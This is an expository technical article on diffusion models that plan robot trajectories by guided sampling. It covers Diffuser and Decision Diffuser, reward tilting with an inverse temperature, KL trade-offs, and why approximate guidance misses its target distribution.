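# Trajectory diffusion models that plan by guided sampling

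## How can sampling from a generative model produce a plan?

A generative model learns from a collection of examples to produce new ones of the same kind. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, do this by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps until a realistic example remains. A trajectory diffusion model learns from recorded sequences of situations and actions, such as a robot's joint positions and motor torques over a few seconds, and each sample is a new sequence of that kind. A controller can use the sample as a plan because it contains both the actions to take and the situations that should result.

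An ordinary sample only resembles the recordings, whether good or bad. To get a plan that serves a purpose, the user steers the denoising towards high reward, towards a stated condition, or between a fixed start and goal. This steering is called guidance. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) used it to build a planner called Diffuser. In *Diffusion Model for Planning*, a review of 41 papers, Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024) describe Diffuser as a pioneering study. Most later systems are variations on its design.

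### Acting well from recorded data

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems can learn to act from rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. At time t the system is in a state sₜ, a list of numbers that describes the situation, and the controller chooses an action aₜ. The environment's dynamics then produce the next state, sometimes with some randomness, and the controller receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), a number measuring how good that step was. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions over some horizon. Its return J(τ) is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions.

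In reinforcement learning, the learner usually works online, trying actions and improving from the results. That is expensive with real robots and dangerous in driving or medicine. Offline reinforcement learning instead gives the learner a fixed dataset, recorded by another controller, and allows no new interaction until deployment. The central difficulty is distributional shift. To do better than the recorded behaviour, the learner has to act differently from it, but its predictions are least reliable where the data are sparse.

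One natural way to plan is to train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then use a trajectory optimizer to search for the action sequence with the highest predicted return. Janner and colleagues argue that this rarely works because a strong optimizer finds errors in the learned model that inflate the predicted return. They write that the resulting plans "look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". Many practitioners therefore resorted to weak optimizers, such as trying random action sequences and keeping the best.

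Recent work still finds that planners exploit errors in learned models. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used the cross-entropy method to plan with a learned model of a task where an agent must pass through a door in a wall. The method samples many action sequences, keeps the best few and samples again around them. They executed the current plan after every round of search. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the model's predicted cost kept falling. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse, and proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. The theorem doesn't establish how often a search will land on a reversal, but this happened often in the wall task.

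Janner and colleagues responded by removing the separate optimizer and training a model of whole trajectories, so that sampling from the model is nearly the same as planning with it. Searching only among trajectories that are likely under the model should, in principle, leave less room to exploit the model's errors, though guidance reintroduces some optimization pressure.

### From noise to data

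The diffusion part follows Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who worked with images; the mathematics is the same for trajectories. Write τ⁰ for a clean recorded trajectory and τⁱ for the same trajectory after i steps of added noise. The superscript counts noise steps, whereas the subscript in sₜ counts time in the world. Step i shrinks the data slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance vᵢ. Because sums of Gaussian noise are Gaussian, one formula jumps straight to any noise level:

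τⁱ = √cᵢ · τ⁰ + √(1 − cᵢ) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and cᵢ is the product of (1 − v) over the steps so far. cᵢ falls from near 1 to near 0. In the 1,000-step schedule that Ho and colleagues used, c is about 0.08 halfway through and less than 0.0001 at the end, so almost nothing of the original remains.

Each training step adds noise ε to a recorded example at a randomly chosen level i, and a network ε_θ learns to predict that noise from the corrupted example τⁱ and the level i. The loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖². Training requires no labels or adversary.

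Sampling runs the other way. It begins with pure noise τᴺ and, at each step, computes the mean of the next, slightly cleaner version:

μ = [τⁱ − (vᵢ / √(1 − cᵢ)) · ε_θ(τⁱ, i)] / √(1 − vᵢ)

At each step, the sampler subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise with covariance Σⁱ. Subtracting all the predicted noise at once would produce a blurred average, because at high noise many different originals could lie behind the same corrupted array and the network's best guess is their average. Small steps let the sample move gradually toward one of them.

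The predicted noise, multiplied by a negative factor, estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves the sample towards higher probability, and so towards arrays that resemble the training set. Guidance uses this, because a gradient from any other source can be added to the score.

### A plan as an array

Diffuser represents a trajectory as a two-dimensional array with one column per time step and one row for each state and action variable. For example, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 state variables and 6 action variables, so a 32-step plan is an array of 736 numbers. The model denoises all of them together.

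Predicting the whole trajectory at once departs from the usual practice of predicting one step after another. Janner and colleagues argue that although physics runs forwards, decisions depend on the future, because the right next state on the way to a goal depends on where the goal is. A model that generates timesteps strictly in order has no natural way to let the last one influence the first. Joint prediction also avoids the compounding of small errors that occurs when a one-step model takes its own output as input.

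The network is a U-Net, an architecture from image processing that repeatedly compresses its input and then expands it again. Its convolutions run only along the time axis. Each convolution computes an output from a small window of neighbours, so a single denoising step mostly makes nearby columns consistent with one another, for example by making a state follow from the previous state and action. Over many steps these corrections spread until the whole plan is consistent. Because the network is convolutional, the user can change the length of the plan after training by starting from a longer or shorter array of noise.

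Locality also helps a planner join parts of different training trajectories, which researchers call stitching. If the data contain trips from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C, a planner that can stitch can still produce a route from A to C. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight-line trajectories and obtained V-shaped ones, joined where two lines cross. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) also supports the link between locality and stitching. It found that a transformer could not handle new combinations and tended to reproduce whole training samples when every position had direct access to the start and goal, while a U-Net that received them only as fixed neighbouring entries could stitch. However, a purely local model does not favour any overall shape for the route.

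### Adding a purpose

So far the model produces plausible behaviour, which may be mediocre. Let p(τ) be the distribution that it has learned, the trajectory prior. Diffuser aims to sample from a reweighted version:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · h(τ)

The factor p(τ) is high for realistic trajectories, and h(τ) is high for useful ones. The function h can encode a reward to maximize, a goal to reach, or a history of observations that the plan must continue. Since p contains no reward, one trained model can handle many tasks in the same environment with a different h for each. Fixing entries of the array, such as the start and the goal, corresponds to setting h to zero for every plan with different values there. This is inpainting, which in images means filling in a missing part.

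To plan for high reward, Janner and colleagues borrow an approach that treats control as probabilistic inference. They suppose that each time step is "optimal" with probability exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)). Rewards must not be positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but subtracting a constant from every reward does not affect how plans of a fixed length compare. The probability that all steps are optimal is the product of these terms, exp(J(τ)). Setting h to that value turns the search for good plans into sampling plans conditioned on every step being optimal.

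Exact sampling from this product is intractable. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, set out the approximation that Diffuser uses, under the name classifier guidance. At each denoising step the unguided model proposes a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Multiply it by h, and replace log h near μ with a straight line of slope g. In one dimension the log-probability is then

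−(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + g · (x − μ) + constant,

which is another parabola of the same width with its peak at μ + σ²g. So the guided step is the old step with its mean shifted by Σg. The straight-line replacement is safe only if log h bends little over the width of the Gaussian, which holds when there are many small steps and becomes doubtful when there are few.

For images, g is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the desired class, and for plans it is ∇J, the gradient of the return. Both require a predictor that works on partly denoised input, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images, and Diffuser's return predictor estimates returns from noisy trajectories.

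Dhariwal and Nichol also multiplied the gradient by a number, the guidance scale, which in theory acts as an inverse temperature that sharpens h. With an unconditional image model and a scale of 1, their classifier gave the desired class a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look like that class. A scale of 10 raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the pictures convincing, but it reduced recall, a measure of how much of the real variety the samples cover, from 0.65 to 0.44.

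### The planning loop

Diffuser's algorithm needs a trained denoiser, a trained return predictor J, a guidance scale α and the covariances Σⁱ.

1. Observe the current state s and draw an array of pure noise, τᴺ.
2. Run the denoiser on the current array to get μ, the mean of the next, cleaner array.
3. Compute the gradient ∇J(μ), which gives for every entry of the plan the direction that raises the predicted return.
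4. Draw the next array from a Gaussian with mean μ + αΣⁱ∇J(μ) and covariance Σⁱ.
5. Overwrite the first state of the plan with s, so that the plan starts where the system really is.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.
7. Execute the first action, observe the new state, and begin again from step 1.

Step 7 is receding-horizon control, in which the controller plans far ahead, acts briefly, and then plans again with new information. This limits the damage from errors late in a plan, because the controller usually replans before reaching them.

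The shift in step 4 can be much smaller than the random noise. Suppose an entry has variance 0.01, the gradient there is 5 and α is 0.1. The shift is then 0.005, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Such small shifts still affect the plan because they recur at every denoising step, and the denoiser adjusts the rest of the plan to fit in between. The shift also shrinks with Σⁱ, so guidance acts mainly while the plan is still vague.

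For the locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies learn to run or hop, Janner and colleagues used 20 denoising steps, a horizon of 32 steps and a guidance scale α of 0.1, except on the hopper-medium-expert dataset, which needed α = 0.0001. When they shortened the horizon, they also had to lower α, for example to 0.001 for 4-step plans with HalfCheetah. The same α evidently does not guide sampling equally strongly in every task, which is one reason not to treat it as a calibrated measure of guidance strength.

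The loop is slow because every action requires a full round of denoising. Janner and colleagues sped it up by warm-starting, which means adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising from there. On one walking task, using a tenth of the denoising steps reduced performance only slightly.

### Guidance without a separate predictor

Classifier guidance has an awkward feature. Following the gradient of a predictor is also how one constructs adversarial examples against it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised this concern for images and proposed a method with no separate classifier. They train one denoiser that receives a condition y, such as a class label, and at random they replace y with a blank token. The network thereby learns both a conditional and an unconditional prediction. Sampling combines them:

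ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(τⁱ, y) − w · ε_θ(τⁱ, blank)

With w = 0, this is plain conditional sampling. With w above 0, it extrapolates past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one. For example, if the conditional prediction for an entry is 0.5 and the unconditional one is 0.3, w = 1 gives 0.7. Some papers write 1 + w as ω, so readers have to check which convention a reported scale uses.

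*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which applies this to plans. The condition is the return that a trajectory achieved, a constraint that it satisfied or a skill that it showed. To get a good plan, the user asks for a high return. Decision Diffuser also differs from Diffuser in generating only states. A separate inverse dynamics model, a small network f(s, s′), then infers the action that leads from each state to the next. The training loss adds the squared error of these actions to the denoising loss.

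An inverse dynamics model infers actions from two states, so it can recover only what those states determine. In the models that Tian and colleagues studied, five actions separate consecutive predicted states. In one navigation task, a network could predict the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but it predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their mean. Neither generating actions together with states nor inferring them afterwards guarantees a plan that works. In an example from *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025), which proposes a rival method, Diffuser generated infeasible trajectories, while Decision Diffuser produced plausible states but actions that diverged when executed.

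### How the field keeps score

Most of the evidence on these planners comes from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets with matching simulators that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released. To compare tasks with different reward units, they rescale the average return:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 is the return of an agent that acts at random, and 100 is the return of a reference expert. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these returns as −280.18 for the random agent and 12,135.0 for the expert. Diffuser's score of 42.8 on the medium dataset is therefore a return of about 5,034.

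The expert is a reference point that a planner can outscore. In the locomotion tasks, the expert is an agent trained online with a standard algorithm. In Maze2D, where a ball must navigate to a goal, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and Diffuser scores above 100 in every maze. Dataset names describe the quality of the data. "Medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped early, "medium-replay" data are everything that policy experienced up to that point, and "medium-expert" data mix expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts.

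On nine locomotion datasets, planning by sampling was competitive with the best methods of its time, but not clearly better. Diffuser averaged 77.5, compared with 77.6 and 77.0 for two established offline algorithms, CQL and IQL, and 51.9 for behavioural cloning, which imitates the data. Its advantage over behavioural cloning varied widely. On HalfCheetah medium, Diffuser scored 42.8 and behavioural cloning 42.6, while on the medium-replay data for Hopper, a one-legged jumper, they scored 93.6 and 18.1.

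Fu and colleagues warn that tuning settings by trial in the simulator gives an overoptimistic picture of truly offline use, where no such trials are possible. This warning applies to settings like the guidance scale, which has to be a thousandth of its usual value for one dataset.

Janner and colleagues also used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside a conventional optimizer, but this did no better than random. They concluded that Diffuser's strength comes from coupling the model with the planner, because accurate prediction alone had not been enough.

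## What does the guidance scale set in theory?

Under ideal conditions, the guidance scale determines a target distribution over plans, and exact formulas give that distribution's average return and its distance from the recorded behaviour. Janner and colleagues had to retune the scale from task to task.

### From rewards to probabilities

Diffuser's optimality probabilities come from a framework called control as inference, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out. Levine grants that the choice of exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)) for each step looks arbitrary at first. It makes p(optimal | τ) = exp(J(τ)) for a whole plan, and Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of plans, given that they are optimal:

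p(τ | optimal) = p(τ) · exp(J(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(τ) · exp(J(τ)) over all plans, or the integral if plans are continuous, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Weighting each plan by exp(J(τ)) gives the same distribution without the notion of optimal steps, and rewards may then be positive.

In Levine's basic model, p(τ) contains only the environment's dynamics and a uniform choice among actions. If the dynamics are deterministic, the resulting behaviour maximizes expected reward plus the entropy, or randomness, of the actions. A trajectory diffusion model replaces the uniform choice with recorded behaviour, so its samples balance high return against similarity to that behaviour.

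To control this trade, multiply the return by a number β ≥ 0:

p_β(τ) = p(τ) · exp(βJ(τ)) / Z_β

This is the tilted distribution, and β is its inverse temperature. The distribution equals the prior at β = 0 and concentrates on the plans with the highest return as β grows.

Dhariwal and Nichol point out for images that multiplying the gradient of a log-probability by s gives the gradient of the log of that probability raised to the power s, because s · log p = log(pˢ). For plans, the probability is exp(J), and raising it to the power s gives exp(sJ). Diffuser's guidance scale α therefore plays the role of β.

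Recent planners have an explicit target distribution. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Huang, Balim and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller for a four-legged robot that aims to sample plans in proportion to p(τ) · exp(λR(τ)), restricted to plans that satisfy constraints such as joint limits. R is the reward of a whole trajectory, and λ is the inverse temperature β. The algorithm also multiplies the reward gradient by λ, so in theory the user sets β directly. However, the robot draws several candidate plans and executes the one with the highest reward, which favors high-reward plans more strongly than λ alone does.

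### Three plans

Suppose that a legged robot can walk, jog or sprint. Its recordings give these plans prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their estimated returns are 1, 2 and 3. To tilt at β = 1, multiply each probability by e raised to the return. This gives 2.45 for walking, 0.67 for jogging and 0.20 for sprinting. The three weights add up to 3.31, and dividing by that sum gives the tilted probabilities. The same arithmetic at other settings gives:

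| β | Walk | Jog | Sprint | Expected return | Variance of return | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.32 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 2.46 | 0.52 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 2.94 | 0.07 | 4.2 |

The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how far a new distribution q has moved from the prior p:

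KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) · ln(q(τ) / p(τ))

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is zero if the distributions are identical and grows when q puts weight on plans that are rare under p. If the robot sprinted every time, the divergence would be ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats, the largest possible value for this prior. At β = 5, the divergence is already most of the way to that maximum.

Tilting multiplies the odds of one plan over another by exp(β × the difference in their returns). Before tilting, sprinting is 90 times less likely than walking, but its return is 2 units higher, so it becomes more likely than walking once β exceeds ln(90)/2 ≈ 2.25. At β = 5, each extra unit of return offsets a factor of 148 in prior probability, and an extra 2.8 units would offset odds of a million to one, whether or not the estimated return is accurate.

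### The best trade between return and resemblance

Other ways of favouring good plans exist, such as keeping only the top tenth. What singles out the exponential is that, among all distributions q over plans, the tilted distribution maximizes

E_q[J] − (1/β) · KL(q‖p)

The first term is the expected return under q. The second charges a price of 1/β units of return for every nat of departure from the prior. The proof is short, and Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, a set of lecture notes, sets it out. Inserting the formula for p_β into the definition of KL gives

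KL(q‖p_β) = KL(q‖p) − β · E_q[J] + ln Z_β

Rearranging and dividing by β gives

E_q[J] − (1/β) · KL(q‖p) = (1/β) · ln Z_β − (1/β) · KL(q‖p_β)

Only the last term on the right-hand side depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So q = p_β is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is (1/β) · ln Z_β. *How to post-train on a surrogate*, a 2026 paper on training against an imperfect reward, proves the same result for finite sets, which cover the robot example.

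At β = 1 the tilted distribution scores 1.32 − 0.12 = 1.20, which equals ln 3.31. The unchanged prior scores 1.11, and always sprinting scores 3 − 4.6 = −1.6. At β = 5 each nat of divergence from the prior lowers the score by only 0.2, so always sprinting scores 2.08, nearly as much as the tilted distribution's 2.09. At high β, the compromise is therefore almost the same as maximizing return alone.

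The tilted distribution also solves the reverse problem of reaching a required average return with the least change from the prior. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the required return lies above the prior's average and below its best attainable value, exactly one β reaches it. The resulting distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the prior of any distribution that achieves at least this return. For the robot, an average return of 2 requires β ≈ 2.25, which gives a KL divergence of 1.27 nats. Jogging every time and an even mix of walking and sprinting also average 2, but their KL divergences are 2.41 and 1.66 nats.

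Gourabathina and colleagues apply this to image generation. Their method sets a target score for how well an image fits its prompt, scores previews that take little compute, and estimates the smallest β that would reach the target. It therefore uses stronger guidance on prompts the model handles badly. The same idea would let a planner's user choose a target return and solve for β instead of setting β directly.

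### How quickly the return rises

Differentiating the tilted distribution with respect to β shows how probability moves between plans:

dp_β(τ)/dβ = p_β(τ) · (J(τ) − E_β[J])

E_β is the average under p_β. Plans with above-average returns gain probability and the others lose it, in proportion to their distance from the average. Multiplying both sides by J(τ) and summing over all plans gives

dE_β[J]/dβ = E_β[J²] − (E_β[J])² = Var_β(J)

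The expected return therefore rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the return under the current tilted distribution. Since a variance is never negative, raising β never lowers the expected return.

The identity also shows that changing β has the most effect where the variance of the return is largest. At β = 0, the variance is 0.12 because the robot nearly always walks. It rises to about 0.66 near β = 2, where all three plans have substantial probability, and falls to 0.07 at β = 5, where the robot nearly always sprints. Going from β = 0 to 1 adds 0.21 to the return, while going from 2 to 3 adds 0.63. If every plan had the same return, the variance would be zero and changing β would have no effect.

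*BRAT* (2026), a paper on training language models, writes both the gain in reward and the KL divergence from the prior as integrals of the variance over β. As β increases, expected return rises at the rate Var_β(J) and the KL divergence rises at the rate β · Var_β(J). Dividing the first rate by the second cancels the variance, so at inverse temperature β, a small further departure from the prior raises expected return by 1/β units per nat. This is the same 1/β that weights the KL penalty in the maximization problem. Each further unit of return therefore requires more KL divergence as β rises, whatever the plans are.

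### Continuous plans

Real plans are arrays of continuous numbers. The simplest such case is a single number x with a standard Gaussian prior N(0, 1) and return J = x. The exponent of the tilted density is

−x²/2 + βx = −(x − β)²/2 + β²/2

The term β²/2 does not depend on x, so Z_β cancels it. This leaves N(β, 1), the same bell curve moved β units to the right. Its KL divergence from the prior is β²/2, which is 0.5 nats at β = 1 and 12.5 at β = 5.

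With a prior variance of σ², the shift is βσ². Diffuser uses this rule to shift the mean in each guided denoising step.

Unlike the robot's three plans, the Gaussian has no maximum return. The variance of J stays at 1 as β increases, so the average return keeps rising at the same rate. At β = 5, a draw from the prior exceeds the average guided sample only about once in 3.5 million draws. A dataset of ordinary size would contain nothing like that sample, so the prior and the return estimate would both be extrapolating.

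How much variety a planner loses at a given β also depends on its return function. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives a general rule for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. For a Gaussian, a return that is a linear combination of x and x² changes the parameters but keeps the distribution Gaussian. Suppose J = −(x − 4)²/2, a penalty for ending far from a goal at 4. The tilted distribution then has mean 4β/(1 + β) and variance 1/(1 + β). At β = 1 the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.5; at β = 3 they are 3 and 0.25. The distribution narrows as it moves toward the goal, whereas the linear return left the spread unchanged.

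### What kind of dial β is

If the sampler draws exactly from p_β and J is the true return, raising β never reduces the expected return, and each setting of β achieves its expected return with the smallest possible KL divergence from the prior. Real samplers only approximate p_β. If J is only an estimate, then even with exact sampling, the expected true return changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance between the true return and the estimate under p_β. This covariance can be negative, in which case raising β reduces the expected true return.

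Even when guidance is exact, β has no universal scale, because it is measured per unit of return. Levine notes that a temperature can always be absorbed into the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the distribution unchanged. On HalfCheetah, one point of D4RL score corresponds to about 124 units of raw return, so a β of 1 per point gives the same tilt as a β of 0.008 per raw unit. The same guidance scale therefore tilts the distribution by a different amount on a task with different reward units, which may explain part of the range in Diffuser's settings.

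The KL divergence does not depend on reward units, so it is better suited to comparing tasks. For a continuous-time sampler, Lu shows that the KL divergence caused by steering equals half the expected squared size of guidance's corrections, measured relative to the noise and added up over the run. At each of Diffuser's discrete steps, the corresponding KL divergence per entry is half the squared ratio of the shift to the noise's standard deviation.

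In the earlier example, a shift of 0.005 against noise of 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125 nats, which is negligible for one number at one step. The same shift in all 736 numbers of a HalfCheetah plan at all 20 denoising steps would give 18.4 nats in total. This total is for the whole denoising path, and the KL divergence of the finished plans from the prior can be no larger.

The guarantees also apply to one sampled plan at a time. Under receding-horizon control, departures from the unguided controller accumulate. If each plan has a KL divergence of 0.12 nats, the first action diverges by at most that amount, but the total over 1,000 decisions can reach 120 nats. A value of β that changes one plan only slightly may therefore greatly change behaviour over an episode.

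No finite β can give any probability to a plan that the prior rules out, because zero times any number is zero. Hard constraints like those of Huang and colleagues use this property by setting the probability of forbidden plans to zero. The tilt then reweights only the remaining plans. If only 1% of the prior's plans satisfy the constraints, discarding the rest moves the distribution 4.6 nats of KL divergence from the prior before the reward has any effect.

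### Tilting actions instead of plans

Offline reinforcement learning arrived at the same formula by another route. To limit distributional shift, the learner maximizes estimated value under a penalty for leaving the recorded behaviour. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem as maximizing, on average over recorded states s,

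E_π[Q(s, a)] − (1/β) · KL(π(·|s) ‖ μ(·|s))

Here μ is the behaviour policy, which produced the data, and π is the policy that the learner is looking for. Q(s, a) estimates the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each state this is the problem solved above, with actions in place of plans and Q in place of J. The solution is

π*(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(βQ(s, a))

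A diffusion model of the recorded actions can replace μ, and guidance by Q is then meant to sample from π*. Lu and colleagues treat this as a special case of a family in which an energy function, here −Q, reweights a learned distribution. Ordinary conditional generation is another case, with β = 1 and the negative log-probability of the condition as the energy. Some methods that fine-tune a model's weights are also meant to sample from a distribution of this kind.

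Tilting whole trajectories also favours lucky outcomes when the environment is random, because a trajectory's return depends on luck as well as on the actions taken. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, a gamble returns 3 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and each has a prior probability of 50%. At β = 2, tilting trajectories raises the gamble's probability to 93%, while tilting actions by their average return lowers it to 38%.

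## Does guided sampling reach the distribution it aims at?

Guided sampling usually does not reach the distribution it aims at. The exact results about β apply to finished plans, but guidance acts on partly denoised ones. There, increasing the guidance scale has a different effect from increasing β. A larger scale still tends to favour the desired samples on average, but the user cannot determine β, the expected return or the distance from the prior from the scale.

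### What an exact sampler needs

To end at the tilted distribution, a sampler must follow the right score at every noise level, which is the score of the tilted distribution with that much noise added. Lu and colleagues worked out this score. A noisy plan τⁱ could have come from many clean plans τ⁰, so its probability changes by the average of their tilting factors exp(βJ(τ⁰)):

p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) ∝ pᵢ(τⁱ) · E[exp(βJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ]

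Here pᵢ is the prior at noise level i, and the average weights each clean plan by the probability that it lies behind τⁱ. The gradient of the logarithm has two parts. The diffusion model already estimates the first, ∇ log pᵢ(τⁱ), and the second is the exact guidance:

∇ log E[exp(βJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ]

Diffuser instead trains its return predictor with squared error. The average minimizes squared error, so even a perfect predictor learns E[J(τ⁰) | τⁱ].

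Suppose a noisy plan is equally likely to end with return 0 or 2, so its average return is 1. At β = 1, the exact term is log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43, while β times the average is 1. At β = 5, the exact term is 9.31, while β times the average is 5. The exact term is never smaller than β times the average, because averaging exponentials gives extra weight to the best outcomes.

The two terms also have different gradients. Guidance uses only gradients, so a constant gap between the terms would not affect it. Let q be the chance that the noisy plan ends with return 2. The table gives the derivative of each term with respect to q, which measures how strongly each of three kinds of guidance pushes towards a higher q.

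| q | Exact guidance for β = 5 | Average return × 5 | Exact guidance for β = 1, × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 957 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 | 7.6 |

Exact guidance at β = 5 is very strong when success is unlikely and weakens once success is likely. The scaled average is equally strong everywhere, so it is 96 times too weak in the first row and five times too strong in the last. No single scale can correct both errors. Multiplying the exact gradient for β = 1 by 5 does not work either.

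In the earlier example of a single number x with a goal at 4, exact tilting at β = 3 gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.25. If a sampler taking infinitely many small steps is instead guided by β times the gradient of a perfect squared-error predictor, its samples have mean 4(1 − e^(−β)) and variance (1 − e^(−2β))/(2β), which are 3.80 and 0.17 at β = 3. The guidance is too strong because the exact gradient equals this scaled gradient divided by 1 + β(1 − cᵢ), a factor close to 4 when the sample is almost pure noise. The samples don't match the tilted distribution for any other β either, because a mean of 3.80 would need β ≈ 19, which would give a variance of 0.05.

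With the linear return J = x, by contrast, the two gradients agree at every noise level, because the uncertainty about the clean x does not depend on the noisy sample's position and so adds only a constant to the exact term.

Some methods don't use a trained return predictor. Diffusion posterior sampling instead applies the return function to the denoiser's estimate of the clean plan, but that estimate is an average of the candidate plans and may resemble none of them. If half the candidates pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average plan hits the pillar. Lu and colleagues show that this guidance is also inexact.

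### Does the gap grow with the size of the plan?

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, argue that it does. For a plan with d entries, they give this lower bound on the distance between the exact gradient and that of a perfect squared-error predictor:

distance ≥ k · √d / √(1 − cᵢ)

The constant k is positive and does not depend on d, so making a plan four times as long would double the bound. Lee and Choi conclude that inexact guidance is worst for long horizons and high-dimensional robots, and use this to motivate a step that projects samples back towards the data manifold.

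The bound is stated for at least one noisy plan, which need not be typical. The only stated condition on the return is that it is not constant, but the proof also assumes that the clean plan is Gaussian around the rescaled noisy one, and that for some noisy plan the error in weighting lines up with the noise. Such a plan need not exist. With a linear return and the same Gaussian assumption, the gap is zero for every noisy plan in any dimension. The square-root growth is therefore plausible for strongly curved returns, but it does not hold in general.

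### Learning the exact term

Lu and colleagues propose a different training objective, contrastive energy prediction. Each training step takes K clean plans, adds noise of the same level to all of them, and asks a network f to score the noisy versions. The loss is

−Σₖ yₖ · log( exp(f(τₖⁱ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(τⱼⁱ)) ), with yₖ = exp(βJ(τₖ⁰)) / Σⱼ exp(βJ(τⱼ⁰))

The label yₖ is plan k's share of the group's total exponentiated return. For two plans with returns 0 and 2, the labels at β = 1 are 0.12 and 0.88. The network predicts these labels from the noisy plans alone. Its predictions are best when exp(f) is proportional to E[exp(βJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ], and the unknown constant does not affect the gradient of f.

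Lu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and network capacity, the gradient of the best f is exactly the required guidance for any K above 1. The proof covers the version where yₖ is the raw exponential exp(βJ(τₖ⁰)). Because a few large returns can make that version unstable, they trained the normalized one above, which is unbiased only in the limit of large K. The labels also depend on β, so each value of β needs its own network. At β = 5 the two labels become 0.00005 and 0.99995, and the network learns almost entirely from the best plan in each group.

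In tests on two-dimensional distributions, the contrastive method came closer to the target than squared-error guidance and diffusion posterior sampling, especially at large β. For offline reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues guided single actions rather than whole plans. The dataset usually holds only one action for each state, so they generated the K alternatives with a diffusion model of the recorded behaviour. Their method averaged 86.6 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, against 75.3 for Diffuser and 81.8 for Decision Diffuser. On AntMaze, where a simulated ant-like robot must walk through a maze, it averaged 78.3, against 74.2 for the best competing method.

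These scores do not isolate the benefit of exact guidance, because the methods also differ in what they generate and how they estimate value. Diffusion-QL, which also steers a diffusion model of actions with a critic, scored 86.3 on locomotion with 50 candidate actions to choose from and 75.6 with only one. The contrastive method reached the level of the higher score with one candidate, which is at least consistent with better guidance.

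On images, the contrastive method only matched classifier guidance. At a resolution of 256 × 256 and 250 steps, its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, was 4.74, against 4.59 for the classifier. The theory predicts this, because a classifier trained on noisy images learns the probability that the clean image belongs to the class, which is an average over possible clean images. The gradient of its log-probability is therefore the exact guidance for a scale of 1.

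### Multiplying an exact gradient

At any guidance scale s other than 1, even a perfect classifier gives the wrong gradient. Let P be the probability that a clean sample meets the condition. To sample from the prior reweighted by Pˢ, guidance needs the gradient of log E[Pˢ | τⁱ]. Multiplying a perfect classifier's gradient by s instead gives the gradient of log (E[P | τⁱ])ˢ, which raises P to the power s after averaging over clean samples rather than before. Classifier-free guidance with s = 1 + w has the same error, and Decision Diffuser uses this form of guidance.

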